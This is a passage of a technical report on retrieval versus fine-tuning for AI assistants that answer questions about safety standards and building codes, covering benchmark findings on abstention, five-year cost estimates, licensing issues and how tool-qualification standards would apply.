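Mapes and colleagues blame the plant's document for the wrong table reference. The passage describes the peak pressure as "below the design pressure of 54 psig, as shown in table 6.2-6". This wording could also mean that the table shows the calculated peak pressure, in which case the document was right and the model misread it.

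#### A code of record from another plant

In a more serious error, the draft that AiVA wrote with retrieved documents listed the code of record as the 1974 Edition of ASME Section III, with addenda through Summer 1974, instead of the 1968 Edition.

The draft's reference to the wrong edition matches another plant's application almost word for word. The prompt contained ten retrieved pages about Farley and, as examples, the same section from other plants' applications. In the report's appendix, the Millstone plant's excerpt cites the 1974 Edition with the Summer 1974 addenda. Two coolant temperatures in the draft, 553.8 °F and 557.4 °F, match the Shearon Harris plant's excerpt.

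The model therefore probably combined true statements about two other plants into a false description of Farley. The draft written without retrieval included no edition, but one draft of each kind is too few to show whether retrieval contributed to the error.

To catch this error, a reviewer needed to know which edition governs Farley, and the draft gave no hint that this was in doubt.

### Korean fire rules with one document missing

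Chae and colleagues built the SearchFireSafety benchmark to test what happens when a rule depends on a second document. In South Korean fire law, an act states the general duty, and the decrees, rules and technical standards below it supply the details.

One real question was whether a building's open-air corridor counts towards the floor area. The owner needed to know because the area helps determine whether the storey is legally a "windowless floor", which needs extra equipment such as sprinklers. Under the fire decree, a floor is windowless if its openings total no more than 1/30 of the floor area. A separate decree under the Building Act defines the floor area as the area enclosed by the centrelines of the walls or columns. A model with only the fire decree has the 1/30 limit but not the method for measuring the area.

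The researchers had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions that require two linked documents to answer, and kept 3,395 after filtering. They gave each model both documents, then only one. With one document, the correct choice was that the question could not be answered, and the prompt told the models to choose that option when the answer wasn't in the text.

| Model | Correct with both documents | Answered anyway with one document |
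|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 86.1% | 45.6% |
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 81.7% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.5% | 48.7% |
| HyperClovaX 14B | 84.5% | 57.0% |

HyperClovaX did almost as well as GPT-4o with both documents, but answered twice as often when one was missing. A test that always supplies the right documents would not reveal this difference.

Some of the answers given with one document probably matched the law. With no documents, the models chose the right option for 56% to 67% of the questions, so they could get many of the definitions right from memory or by guessing. But an engineer who received such an answer would see a real provision and no sign that the definition came from the model's memory.

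The benchmark also includes 876 real questions from the public, with answers from the National Fire Agency. GPT-4o's written answers, graded against the agency's, were acceptable 24.5% of the time without documents, 44.0% with the first five search results and 59.0% with the correct documents. GPT-4o also did the grading, and it was stricter than human graders. Two of the researchers accepted 72% of the answers they checked, while GPT-4o accepted 62% of the same answers.

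### Why a little evidence can stop a model from abstaining

A passage on the right subject can make a model less cautious, even when the passage lacks the evidence needed to answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this on general knowledge questions in *Sufficient Context*. They call the context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible and definite answer. Without passages, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 84.1%. With retrieved passages, these rates fell to 18.6% and 52%. GPT-4o's rate fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%.

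Much of that drop is desirable, since the passages let the models answer more questions correctly. But the models also gave wrong answers in many cases where the passages were insufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that any relevant text may increase a model's confidence. The models tested are now old, though newer work on small models has found a similar effect.

In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) tested how language models respond to passages that are true but too general. They asked the models which disease a drug treats and supplied passages that named the exact disease, only its broader family, or neither. The passage about one antibiotic mentioned pneumonia, while the expected answer was a particular bacterial pneumonia. All five models picked a specific kind instead of abstaining.

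Compared with no passage, an uninformative passage raised the abstention rate of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by 28.5 percentage points. A passage that named only the disease's family raised it by 14.7 points. When the models did answer, they were right 84% to 95% of the time if the passage named the exact disease, but only 45% to 59% of the time if it named only the family.

The researchers then edited the passages to check the cause. In one version they replaced the name of the exact disease with that of its disease family, and in the other they deleted the sentence. The models abstained 17.4 points less often with the family named than with the sentence deleted. Since the question was the same in both versions, naming the family must have made the models more likely to answer.

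The questions were multiple-choice, which probably encouraged guessing. In a smaller test without options, no model named the exact disease when the passage gave only its family, and many repeated the family. An engineer who asks an open question might therefore get a vague answer instead of a wrong one, but a yes-or-no question about compliance is closer to the multiple-choice test.

#### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

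Telling a model to use only the supplied text can work very well when the text lacks part of the answer. Mohammadi gave two models reference material that covered some parts of a three-part question. Without such an instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding one sentence that told them to answer only from the material and point out gaps reduced these rates to zero and 6%, respectively.

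In most of the remaining errors, the model made a clause stronger than it was, as with the English score. The first automatic judge found unsupported additions in 2% and 8% of the answers to covered parts. A stronger judge found them in 17% and 19% of the same answers. The test had only 30 cases, but it suggests that the instruction doesn't stop models from reading advice as a requirement.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, found that instructing small models to abstain worked when evidence was missing but not when the evidence pointed to a wrong answer. A construction clause retrieved for a factory question is misleading in this way because it gives a complete and plausible but wrong answer.

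Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* that unhelpful passages made models overconfident, but could also make them refuse questions they were able to answer.

### Experts and the Hong Kong fire code

In *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on Hong Kong's building fire code. The prompts contained no text from the code, so the models mostly answered from memory, although Grok-4 could also search the web. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and two practising experts had to approve each one. The final set has 400 multiple-choice and 100 open questions.

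The commercial models got about 80% to 90% of the multiple-choice questions right when the prompt mentioned Hong Kong. Open questions were harder. One describes a restaurant for 80 people whose main exit door opens inwards. The reference answer is that the door isn't acceptable, because a door serving more than 30 people must open in the direction of escape.

Architects and fire engineers rated the open answers of five models without knowing which model wrote them. Average accuracy scores ranged from 57.4 for Qwen2.5 7B to 65.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers left out 32 of the 100 questions because the experts disagreed too strongly about the answers. Those questions may well have been the hardest to interpret, so the scores could be too favourable. Qiu and colleagues say that even the Buildings Department may interpret the same provision in different ways.

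The rating scale is generous to misapplied clauses:

| Fault in the answer | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Small inaccuracy or omission | 90 |
| Real but irrelevant clause cited | 80 |
| Critical information omitted | 60 |
| Invented content | 30 |
| Fundamental misunderstanding of the rule | 0 |

A model whose only fault was citing a real but irrelevant clause in every answer would average 80, which is higher than any of the five models scored. A buyer could not tell from such a score whether the system usually cites the governing clause. For compliance work, an answer should score zero if an irrelevant clause changes its verdict.

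#### Would a reviewer notice?

None of these studies compared reviewers who saw a citation with reviewers who didn't, so they can't show whether citations make engineers less careful. The Hong Kong results give one reason for concern, because all five models scored higher for clarity (67.2 to 79.4) than for accuracy, which means a well-written answer was often wrong or incomplete. None of the automatic measures of similarity to the reference answer tracked the experts' accuracy ratings.

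Qiu and colleagues noticed that some raters reacted the other way, becoming more sceptical and giving lower scores once they knew that the text came from AI. But these raters had been asked to look for errors and had a reference answer beside them. An engineer with a deadline and a correctly quoted clause has no such instruction or reference answer.

Small changes in meaning are hard to spot, even for someone looking for them. Mohammadi wrote the reference material and the marking rules, then graded 30 parts of the models' answers by hand. These grades matched the first automatic judge's on 20 parts and the stronger judge's on 22. A rereading showed that three answers Mohammadi had marked as strengthened were close paraphrases, and that Mohammadi had missed one where the model dropped the word "most". The reference material was only a few sentences long, so checking answers against a full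 standard would be harder.

### Errors with no source to check

A fine-tuned model can make the same mistakes without citing a source. It might answer "6 feet" to the factory question because construction rules were more common in its training data. A citation to § 1926.501 would let the engineer open the section and see that it belongs to the construction rules, but without one the engineer has to find the governing rule from scratch.

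A correct answer can also lack a reference document to support it. When Idaho's search failed to find the containment pressure, AiVA gave the right value, 54 psig, from memory.

A missing citation may prompt the engineer to check the answer, whereas a genuine clause may look like proof that it's right. The studies don't measure which effect is stronger. If the engineer does check, retrieval has the clear advantage, because even the wrong clause gives them a place to start.

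Fine-tuning can also make a retrieval system less likely to abstain when a document it needs is missing. Chae and colleagues continued training Qwen3 8B and 32B on legal text. Both models became more accurate when given either no documents or both documents, but they abstained less often when one was missing. The researchers think the training made the models more fluent and more prone to giving an answer.

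Joren and colleagues trained models directly to abstain by replacing some training answers with "I don't know". The tuned models often gave more correct answers, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

### Asking for the facts of the job first

The question "At what height do I need fall protection?" has no single answer, so a system should ask about the job before it searches. Joren and colleagues similarly count the context for an ambiguous question as sufficient only if it resolves the ambiguity and answers the resulting question.

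For fall protection, the system would need to know:

- the industry and the task
- the surface the person is standing on
- whether dangerous equipment lies below

For the worker in the factory, knowing the industry and the task rules out the heights that apply to construction, scaffolds and steel erection. Whether a definition or an exception applies depends on the surface and the equipment. A project register can supply the location and the governing edition, so the engineer doesn't have to enter them each time.

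The Hong Kong study gives some evidence that even one such fact helps. Qiu and colleagues asked the multiple-choice questions with and without naming Hong Kong in the prompt. Naming it raised the score in 12 of 14 comparisons, and the average gain across all 14 was 2.5 points. Claude Opus rose from 81.25% to 86%, and Grok-4 from 83.75% to 90%. Facts that decide between clauses could raise scores more, but nobody has measured this in these tests.

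The method works only if someone knows which facts matter. A form without a question about machinery below the worker will miss that exception every time. People who know the standard therefore have to write the questions and revise them when the standard changes.

### Keeping a clause with its conditions

A system can also attach the scope, definitions and exceptions to each clause, so that the model receives them all together. For the 4-foot clause, the owner would attach the scope sentence from § 1910.21 and the list of exclusions at the start of § 1910.28. According to OSHA's *Duty to have fall protection and falling object protection*, that list begins with portable ladders.

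Software can build some of these links from citations. Chae and colleagues start with the first 15 search results, follow their references to other provisions, and raise those provisions' scores. This increased the share of needed documents among the first ten results from 48.7% to 53.3% with one embedding model, but only from 53.8% to 54.7% with a stronger one. With both models, close to half of the needed documents were still missing from the first ten.

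Many clauses mention exceptions without citing them by number. The 4-foot clause begins "Except as provided elsewhere in this section", which doesn't identify the exceptions. J. J. Keller describes a catch-all clause in the construction rules that fall-protection standards in other subparts of Part 1926 override. A program that looks for paragraph numbers would find none in either clause. One remedy is to retrieve all of § 1910.28 whenever any part of it matches, though this makes the prompt longer. A person has to add the links to rules in other subparts.

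The experiments on drugs and diseases suggest a related remedy. Rayeed and colleagues used a medical classification to list the specific diseases in a family. When they supplied the right family, the list contained the answer 98.5% of the time. When software had to identify the family from the text, it found a usable list containing the answer for only 19.8% of the questions, and a language model did so for 30%. A list of the four fall-protection heights would be just as complete, but the system would still have to work out which job the engineer means. If it can't, it could show all four heights with the jobs each one covers and let the engineer choose.

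### Declining to answer

Abstention works best when the system can detect that something is missing. Rayeed and colleagues told their models to abstain if the passage named only a broad category. Abstention rose by 15.2 points on those passages, but it also rose by 9.1 points on passages that named the exact disease, where correct answers fell by 6.3 points as a result. The instruction made the models more cautious in general, but no better at detecting when a passage was too broad. The models' confidence was little help either, because it was often nearly as high for wrong guesses as for correct answers.

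Joren and colleagues had more success with a separate check. A simple statistical model predicts errors from the answering model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct and a second model's rating of whether the passages are sufficient. The system abstains when the predicted risk is too high. This raised the share of correct answers, among the questions answered, by up to 2 to 10 points. Owners can set a stricter limit for safety work, but the system will then answer fewer questions.

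But a sufficiency check can pass a misapplied clause, because context can be sufficient under the researchers' definition even if the answer it supports is wrong. The construction clause gives a definite height for an employee near an unprotected edge, so a checker could accept it if the input omits that the job is in a factory. The check would have to test whether the clause governs this job, which requires the facts of the job and the scope of the clause.

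## What does each method cost?

With either method, expert time costs far more than computing. In this section's worked example, a firm spends about $114,000 over five years on retrieval or $252,000 on fine-tuning, excluding the licence to use the standards. About 95% of either sum pays engineers to clean the text, check training answers and test the system.

The lifetime costs are:

retrieval = preparation + queries × (search fee + tokens × price) + upkeep

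fine-tuning = preparation + versions × (training + testing) + queries × tokens × price + hosting

Preparation means turning the documents into clean text and building the retrieval index or the fine-tuning examples. Upkeep means adding revised text and rerunning the tests. A version is the first system or any later update. Providers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, so "tokens × price" means input tokens times the input price, plus output tokens times the output price.

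### Which models can a firm still fine-tune?

Some of the strongest models are not available for fine-tuning. OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new customers on 7 May 2026 and will stop accepting jobs from existing ones on 6 January 2027. Its price list, *Flagship models*, gives training prices only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI will shut down both models and every fine-tuned version of them on 14 January 2027. It will also shut down GPT-4o-mini, the model behind DRAFT, that day.

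Anthropic's models are almost as hard to fine-tune. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one of them, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. Google offers fine-tuning for a much newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Supervised fine-tuning for it became generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The notes also describe the newer Gemini 4 models but don't mention fine-tuning for them.

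Firms that want to fine-tune have more choice among open-weight models, which anyone can download. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) covers models with up to 120 billion parameters, and Thinking Machines' *Tinker* can train Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. But a firm that fine-tunes must usually give up the best available model, which it could keep if it used retrieval instead.

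Providers also retire hosted models. Going by the dates in their names, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o will have lasted about 16, 21 and 29 months when they are retired. At that rate, a system used for five years would have to change models two or three times. Each time, the owner of a retrieval system would keep the index and retest with the new model, while the owner of a fine-tuned system would have to retrain and retest.

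### A five-year example

Suppose a firm starts in January 2027 with these assumptions:

- It has ten standards of 500 pages each. At 600 tokens a page, that makes 3 million tokens.
- Engineers ask 200 questions per working day, or 250,000 in five years.
- A prompt with retrieved clauses has 10,000 tokens, and a closed-book prompt has 500. Each answer takes 1,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning.
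- The firm updates the system every six months, which makes ten versions.
- For fine-tuning, a language model writes 20 questions with answers for each page. These 100,000 pairs average 300 tokens, and each version trains on them three times. Each update replaces 5% of them.
- Engineers check 10% of the pairs, as DRAFT's assessors did, at three minutes each.
- Engineers spend six minutes cleaning each page at the start and 20 hours on the text at each update.
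- Testing a version takes 40 hours with retrieval and 100 with fine-tuning, because training can damage answers about clauses that nobody revised.
- An hour of expert time costs $100.

The hours in this example are guesses, so a firm should replace them with its own estimates. The example leaves out writing the test questions because that costs about the same for both methods.

Both systems use Gemini 3.8 Flash. From January, Google Cloud will charge $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens for it, twice the introductory price. Searching the firm's own documents costs $2.50 per 1,000 requests, and training costs $10 per million tokens. A question therefore costs 2.5 cents with retrieval and about 0.8 cents without it.

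| Five-year cost | Retrieval | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the text | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Updating the text | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Checking training answers | none | $72,500 |
| Testing ten versions | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Indexing, or writing examples and training | under $10 | $9,300 |
| Questions | $6,300 | $2,100 |
| **Total** | **$114,300** | **$251,900** |

Indexing all ten standards costs 60 cents with Google's newest embedding model, which is priced at $0.20 per million tokens. OpenAI's *Pricing* listed lower embedding prices in September 2026, from $0.02 to $0.13 per million tokens.

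The hosting term is zero here because Google charges for a tuned model by the token, at the base model's price on its global endpoint. A firm that must keep its data in the US or the EU pays 1.5 times the base price for a tuned model, which would add a little over $1,000.

Fine-tuning saves about 1.7 cents per question because its prompts are shorter. To recover its higher fixed costs, the firm would have to ask about 6,800 questions per working day instead of 200. Retrieval takes less time to test, but even if both methods took 100 hours, it would cost $174,300, still much less than fine-tuning.

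### Which assumption matters most?

Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the rest. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

| Change | Retrieval | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | $114,300 | $251,900 |
| Ten times as many questions | $170,500 | $270,500 |
| Twice as many updates | $174,300 | $406,000 |
| Expert time at $200 an hour | $222,300 | $492,400 |
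| Claude Fable 5.2 instead of Gemini | $138,600 | not available |
| Fable 5.2 searching repeatedly, with 200,000 input and 5,000 output tokens per question | $558,600 | not available |
| Engineers check every training answer | $114,300 | $904,400 |

The share of training answers that engineers check affects cost the most. A firm can keep fine-tuning cheap by having engineers check only 10% of the answers, but the model is then trained on any wrong limits in the other 90%. The biggest budget risk with retrieval is using a strong model that searches many times per question, which a firm could reserve for difficult cases.

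Having experts write the answers would cost even more. At half an hour each, DRAFT's 3,422 training answers would have taken 1,711 hours, or $171,100 at the example's rate of $100 an hour. A training run of that size, about 9.8 million tokens, would cost $49 at OpenAI's price for GPT-4.1 mini.

The rewriting method of Tang and colleagues makes computing a larger share of the cost. At 4,000 tokens of rewrites per token of source, the ten standards become 12 billion tokens. One training pass over them would cost $120,000 at Google's price, if the service accepts that much data. It would cost about $8,800 on the open-weight gpt-oss-120B, at the rented training price of $0.737 per million tokens that Beam (2026) gives for July. Nobody could check all the rewrites, because an engineer who reads 20,000 tokens an hour would need 600,000 hours to read them. Even a 1% sample would take 6,000 hours.

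Fine-tuning a model to read retrieved clauses is much cheaper than teaching it the standards. Deußer and colleagues needed only one graphics processor. If engineers spent 15 minutes checking each of 200 examples, the labour would cost $5,000 at $100 an hour.

Training the search model may not be worth the effort. Deußer and colleagues took a model pretrained on legal text, trained it in two further stages and combined it with BM25. This raised the share of needed passages that appeared in the first ten results from 25.6% to 77.4%. But E5, a larger general-purpose model, found 75.8% without further training.

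Checking the answers also takes expert time, whichever method produced them. Putting DRAFT's 577 questions to Fable 5.2 with retrieved text would cost about $69, or $35 at Anthropic's half-price batch rate for work that can wait. If an assessor spent ten minutes checking each answer, that would add 96 hours, or $9,600 at $100 an hour.

### Putting a whole standard in the prompt

One 500-page standard comes to 300,000 tokens, which fits in the context window of many current models. All ten standards together would not fit, so software has to choose the right one first. If a question depends on two documents, like the one about the heater sheath, the software has to choose both.

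Sending the same long text with every question is expensive unless the provider caches it. With caching, the provider stores the processed text and charges much less to reuse it. The table shows the provider's charges for all 250,000 questions, with 25,000 on each of the ten standards.

| Method | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | $6,300 | $30,600 |
| Whole standard, no cache | $114,600 | $611,000 |
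| Whole standard, cached through an eight-hour day | $48,900 | $85,300 |

On Fable 5.2, reading 300,000 cached tokens costs 6 cents, less than the 8 cents for 10,000 new ones. Most of the remaining cost is for writing the text to the cache. Each one-hour write costs $4.80, so whole-document prompting would cost less than retrieval only if each write served more than about 240 questions. The table's figure for Claude is a best case because it assumes questions arrive often enough to keep every standard cached all day after one write.

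The Gemini figure assumes that Google charges its ordinary input price to load each standard into the cache every morning. Cache storage, at $1 per million tokens per hour, accounts for $30,000 of the total.

Longer prompts can also cost more per token. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's input price doubles for prompts above 272,000 tokens, but Anthropic charges the same rate up to a million tokens on most of its current models.

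With Gemini, whole-document prompting costs about $42,600 more than retrieval over the five years, which is the cost of about 426 hours of expert time. It could still be the better choice if it saved experts that many hours of work on chunks, cross-references and missed clauses.

### Running a model on the firm's own machines

Firms usually buy their own hardware for confidentiality. At 200 questions a day, saving money would not be a reason to buy it, because the provider charges about $1,250 a year for retrieval with Gemini. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that the company keeps data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, although eligible customers can avoid this. Some owners of plant documents could not accept their data being kept for that long.

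Deußer and colleagues estimate that firms in this position can usually run compressed models of up to roughly 12 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, the weights of such a model take up about 6 gigabytes. A trillion-parameter model would need about 500 gigabytes, and therefore several expensive processors.

A firm can use either method with an open-weights model. It can fine-tune the model without sending the standard to anyone, and no provider can retire the model. The hosting cost then includes the machines, electricity and someone to maintain them. The firm also gives up some quality, because the small models it would host make poorer use of retrieved text.

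### The right to use the text

ISO, IEC, BSI and ASTM hold copyright in their standards and sell access under licence. A licence that lets an engineer read a PDF may not let the firm index it or train a model on it. Terms differ between publishers and change over time, so the firm has to check the licence for each standard and ask the publisher in writing about any use the licence doesn't cover.

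Each kind of restriction affects the methods differently:

| Restriction in the licence | Retrieval | Whole document in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copying into a database | Prevents indexing | May prevent caching | May prevent building the training set |
| No sharing with outside services | Requires the firm's own machines | Requires the firm's own machines | Requires the firm's own machines |
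| No training of AI models | Little effect | Little effect | Prevents it |
| Named users only | Limits who may see the passages | Limits who may see the passages | May limit who can use the model |
| Delete all copies when the licence ends | Delete the chunks | Delete the file and the cache | May mean discarding the model |

The last restriction could be the most expensive for fine-tuning. A firm that stops subscribing to one of its ten standards can remove that standard from an index in minutes, but it might have to retrain a fine-tuned model without that standard, unless each standard has its own adapter.

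The example's totals leave out licence fees. Those fees would reverse the result only if retrieval rights cost about $137,600 more over five years than fine-tuning rights. That seems unlikely, because both methods copy the full text and training is the less familiar use.

US federal regulations are works of the federal government and so have no copyright in the United States. Anyone may index § 50.55a or train a model on it. The copyright status of private standards that the law adopts by reference, such as the ASME code, is less clear.

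In September 2023, the federal appeals court in Washington held that noncommercial posting of standards incorporated into law was fair use. Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that posts such standards online for free, therefore did not infringe the copyright of ASTM and two other standards bodies. In October 2024, a federal judge in Philadelphia denied ASTM's request for a preliminary injunction against UpCodes, a company that publishes building codes and sells related services. ASTM appealed.

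These rulings help retrieval more than fine-tuning, because they concern showing people the text of the law. They probably don't help with editions that no law has adopted, such as the 2025 Edition of the ASME code. A firm would also be using the text privately and commercially rather than posting it for the public.

Trial courts have disagreed about whether developers may train models on copyrighted text without permission. In February 2025, a judge in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal cases to train a competing research tool. In June 2025, a judge in California held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Neither case involved safety standards, and later courts may rule differently, so a firm planning to train on a standard without the publisher's permission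 needs current legal advice.

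## What should be tested before engineers rely on such a system?

Testing makes up more than a third of the cost of either system in the five-year example. The amount of testing a firm needs depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do and how likely someone is to catch it. Engineers already judge compilers, test programs and other software tools this way, and they can apply the same rules to a clause assistant.

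### How existing rules grade a tool

Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, a firm first decides whether a fault in the tool could put an error into a safety-related product or leave one undetected. If not, the tool's impact is TI1. Otherwise it is TI2. The firm then rates its confidence that it would prevent or detect the tool's errors, from high (TD1) to low (TD3). Together the ratings give a tool confidence level:

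| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A TCL1 tool does not need qualification, the formal evidence that a tool is fit for a particular use. A firm can qualify a TCL2 or TCL3 tool by, for example, testing it against its requirements or assessing how its maker developed it.

IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, and EN 50716, the standard for rail software, classify tools by what they produce. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that becomes part of the running software. A T2 tool helps with testing or verification, so it can miss a defect but can't create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes to the running software.

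Aviation has DO-330, which accompanies the airborne software standard DO-178C. A tool needs qualification only if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output, according to *FTP 1055 Rev 3*, a discussion paper on the standard. The qualification level then depends on the kind of error the tool could cause and on the software level, from A (failure could be catastrophic) to D (minor effects). LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing*, from a company that sells test tools, sets out the levels, of which TQL-1 is the strictest:

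| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its results also replace other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no other checks replaced | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Other industries can use DO-330 too, but AdaCore, another toolmaker, explains that each has to define its own criteria for choosing a level.

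### Grading two assistants

Suppose a firm has one assistant that looks up clauses and another that drafts compliance findings, such as "the user documentation contains the required evidence". The table grades the two tools under one reading of the rules, and an assessor might grade them differently.

| Rule | Lookup, engineer reads the clause | Drafts, assessor repeats every check | Drafts, assessor samples one in ten |
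|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL3 |
| IEC 61508 and EN 50716 | T1 | T2 | T2 |
| DO-330 | No qualification | No qualification | TQL-5, or TQL-4 for level A or B software if the findings also replace other checks |

The grade for lookup holds only for questions whose answers the engineer can check by reading the clause. An engineer who asks for every clause that applies to a part is unlikely to notice if the answer omits one, so the same software moves from TCL1 to TCL3. A firm could bar such questions or keep its own checklist of applicable clauses.

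Class T1 also seems too lenient for an assistant used for lookup. The assistant writes no code, but an engineer could copy a wrong limit from its answer into a requirement, and a programmer could then build that limit into the product.

An assessor who repeats every check loses much of the time the drafting assistant saved. A firm might instead use a second language model for the checking. FAS's *FTP1009 Rev 6*, a similar discussion paper, advises that tools used to develop or verify a TQL-1 to TQL-4 tool need qualification themselves if nobody verifies their output. A model that grades the assistant's test answers would fall under this rule at TQL-4, unless a person checked its grades.

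Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, propose a risk classification scheme for language models. It combines the model's autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 3, with the impact of a wrong output. They relate impact to severity in the older standards, and autonomy to controllability, or how far a person can correct the result. The lowest risk class includes retrieval tasks in which errors have no effect on the system. Firms may use tools in this class with only a plausibility check. Clause lookup is a retrieval task, but it doesn't belong in this class if a wrong limit could reach a design.

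### Where the rules don't fit

These rules work best for a tool that always gives the same output for the same input, which a language model may not do. Immordino and colleagues ran their drone assistant ten times on each test operation, with a setting that keeps random variation low. On average, its risk indicators took the same value 91.7% of the time. The likely regulatory pathway, which is the route an operator would take to get permission to fly, was the same 83.3% of the time.

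Agreement between runs also didn't guarantee a correct answer. The researchers took the most common value from the ten runs and compared it with labels they had prepared by hand:

| Indicator | Same value across runs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory pathway | 83.3% | 66.6% |
| Ground risk | 86.7% | 80.3% |
| Air risk | 96.7% | 80.3% |
| Depth of assessment | 100% | 100% |

The paper describes five test operations, which would allow only multiples of 20% in the last column, so either the number of cases or the scoring must have been different. With so few cases, the percentages are weak evidence of general accuracy, but they show that one run per question isn't enough. If the system gets a question wrong one time in ten, a single run will miss the error 90% of the time, while ten runs will catch it 65% of the time.

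The range of inputs is another difficulty, because engineers can word a question to an assistant in any way they like, whereas a compiler accepts a defined programming language. In the Idaho study, adding "in psig" to a question changed a right answer to a wrong one.

The stricter DO-330 levels also require records of how the maker developed the tool. Vendors of closed models rarely provide these records, so a firm may have to limit such a model to uses in which a person verifies the output.

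### Building a test set

The best starting point is a random sample of questions that engineers asked on earlier projects. The firm can then add harder cases on purpose:

| Kind of question | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Near-identical clauses | Does a worker at an unguarded edge 5 feet up need fall protection, in a factory and on a construction site? | Yes in the factory, no under the general construction rule |
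| A limit | May a designer use Subsection NH for the heater sheath at 850, 900 and 950 °F? | Yes, yes, no |
| Superseded edition | Which footnote on small welds does the NRC restrict in the 2007 and 2013 Editions? | Footnote 13 to the figure, then footnote 11 to the table |
| Unanswerable | The 950 °F question, with paragraph (b)(1)(vi) removed from the index | The system reports that evidence is missing |
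| Missing fact | At what height do I need fall protection? | The system asks about the job |
| Reworded | The 950 °F question, with "heater jacket" for "heater sheath" | The same answer as before |

It is particularly important to test reworded questions. When Immordino and colleagues asked questions in the regulation's own terms, the search always ranked the right chunk first. With synonyms or a reworked question, it did so 75% of the time. For the reworked questions, checking the first ten results didn't recover the missing chunk. The 75% probably means one miss, since the percentages fit four questions of each kind, although the paper describes five.

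Two people who know the standard should independently write answers to the test questions. If they disagree on a question, it belongs in a separate list, because marking the system wrong on it would be unfair. The firm also needs to keep some questions from the developers. Once developers have changed the system to fix a wrong answer, a correct answer to that question no longer shows how the system handles new ones.

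Even testing may need the publisher's permission. ASHRAE, which publishes standards for heating, ventilation and air conditioning, prohibits entering any of its content into an AI tool.

#### Scoring the search and the model separately

Testers should run each question twice. The first run uses the system's own search. For the second, a tester puts the governing clause into the prompt, along with its definitions and exceptions.

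- If the first answer is wrong and the second is right, the search probably failed.
- If both are wrong, the model misapplied the clause or the answer key has an error. Better search won't help.
- If the first is right although the search missed the clause, the model answered from memory or guessed.

The last case should count as a failure even with a correct verdict, because the engineer has no valid source to check. Citations need their own score for the same reason. In the drone test, retrieval was perfect for questions in the regulation's own words, but the retrieved text and the citations fully supported only half of the answers.

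A fine-tuned model that answers without documents has no search to score, but it can still be tested with and without the clause in the prompt. If it succeeds only when the clause is in the prompt, it didn't learn the clause from training.

#### Testing a drafting assistant

A drafting assistant needs to be tested on cases that don't comply, which the test on NuScale's safety report almost entirely lacked. A firm can create them from the files of a finished project by deleting a test report, changing a limit or substituting a superseded drawing. It can then count how many of these planted faults the assistant reports in its drafts, and how often it reports a fault when given the unaltered files.

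The wording of the drafts needs testing as well. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) instructs a language model that analyses hazards to mark every standard it cites "verify reference", rate its confidence in each finding, and never claim that the analysis meets regulatory requirements. Software can check whether a draft follows all three instructions. But if every reference has the same mark, a reviewer can't tell from the mark which ones are doubtful.

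### How many correct answers are enough?

Suppose each answer has the same probability *p* of being wrong, and the answers are independent. The chance that all *n* answers in a test are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that a clean test leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean test only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table also lists the expert time needed to mark the answers, at ten minutes per answer.

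| Answers, all correct | Error rate could still be as high as | Marking time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 5 hours |
| 150 | about 2% | 25 hours |
| 300 | about 1% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 500 hours |

A system could answer 150 test questions without an error and still give a firm that asks 200 questions a day four wrong answers every working day. The 40 hours of testing per version in the retrieval example would cover 240 answers and, if none were wrong, put an upper bound of about 1.25% on the error rate.

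One error in the test raises the bound from 3 / *n* to about 4.7 / *n*, and two raise it to 6.3 / *n*. A firm would then need about 237 questions with one error, or 315 with two, to show that the rate is below 2%.

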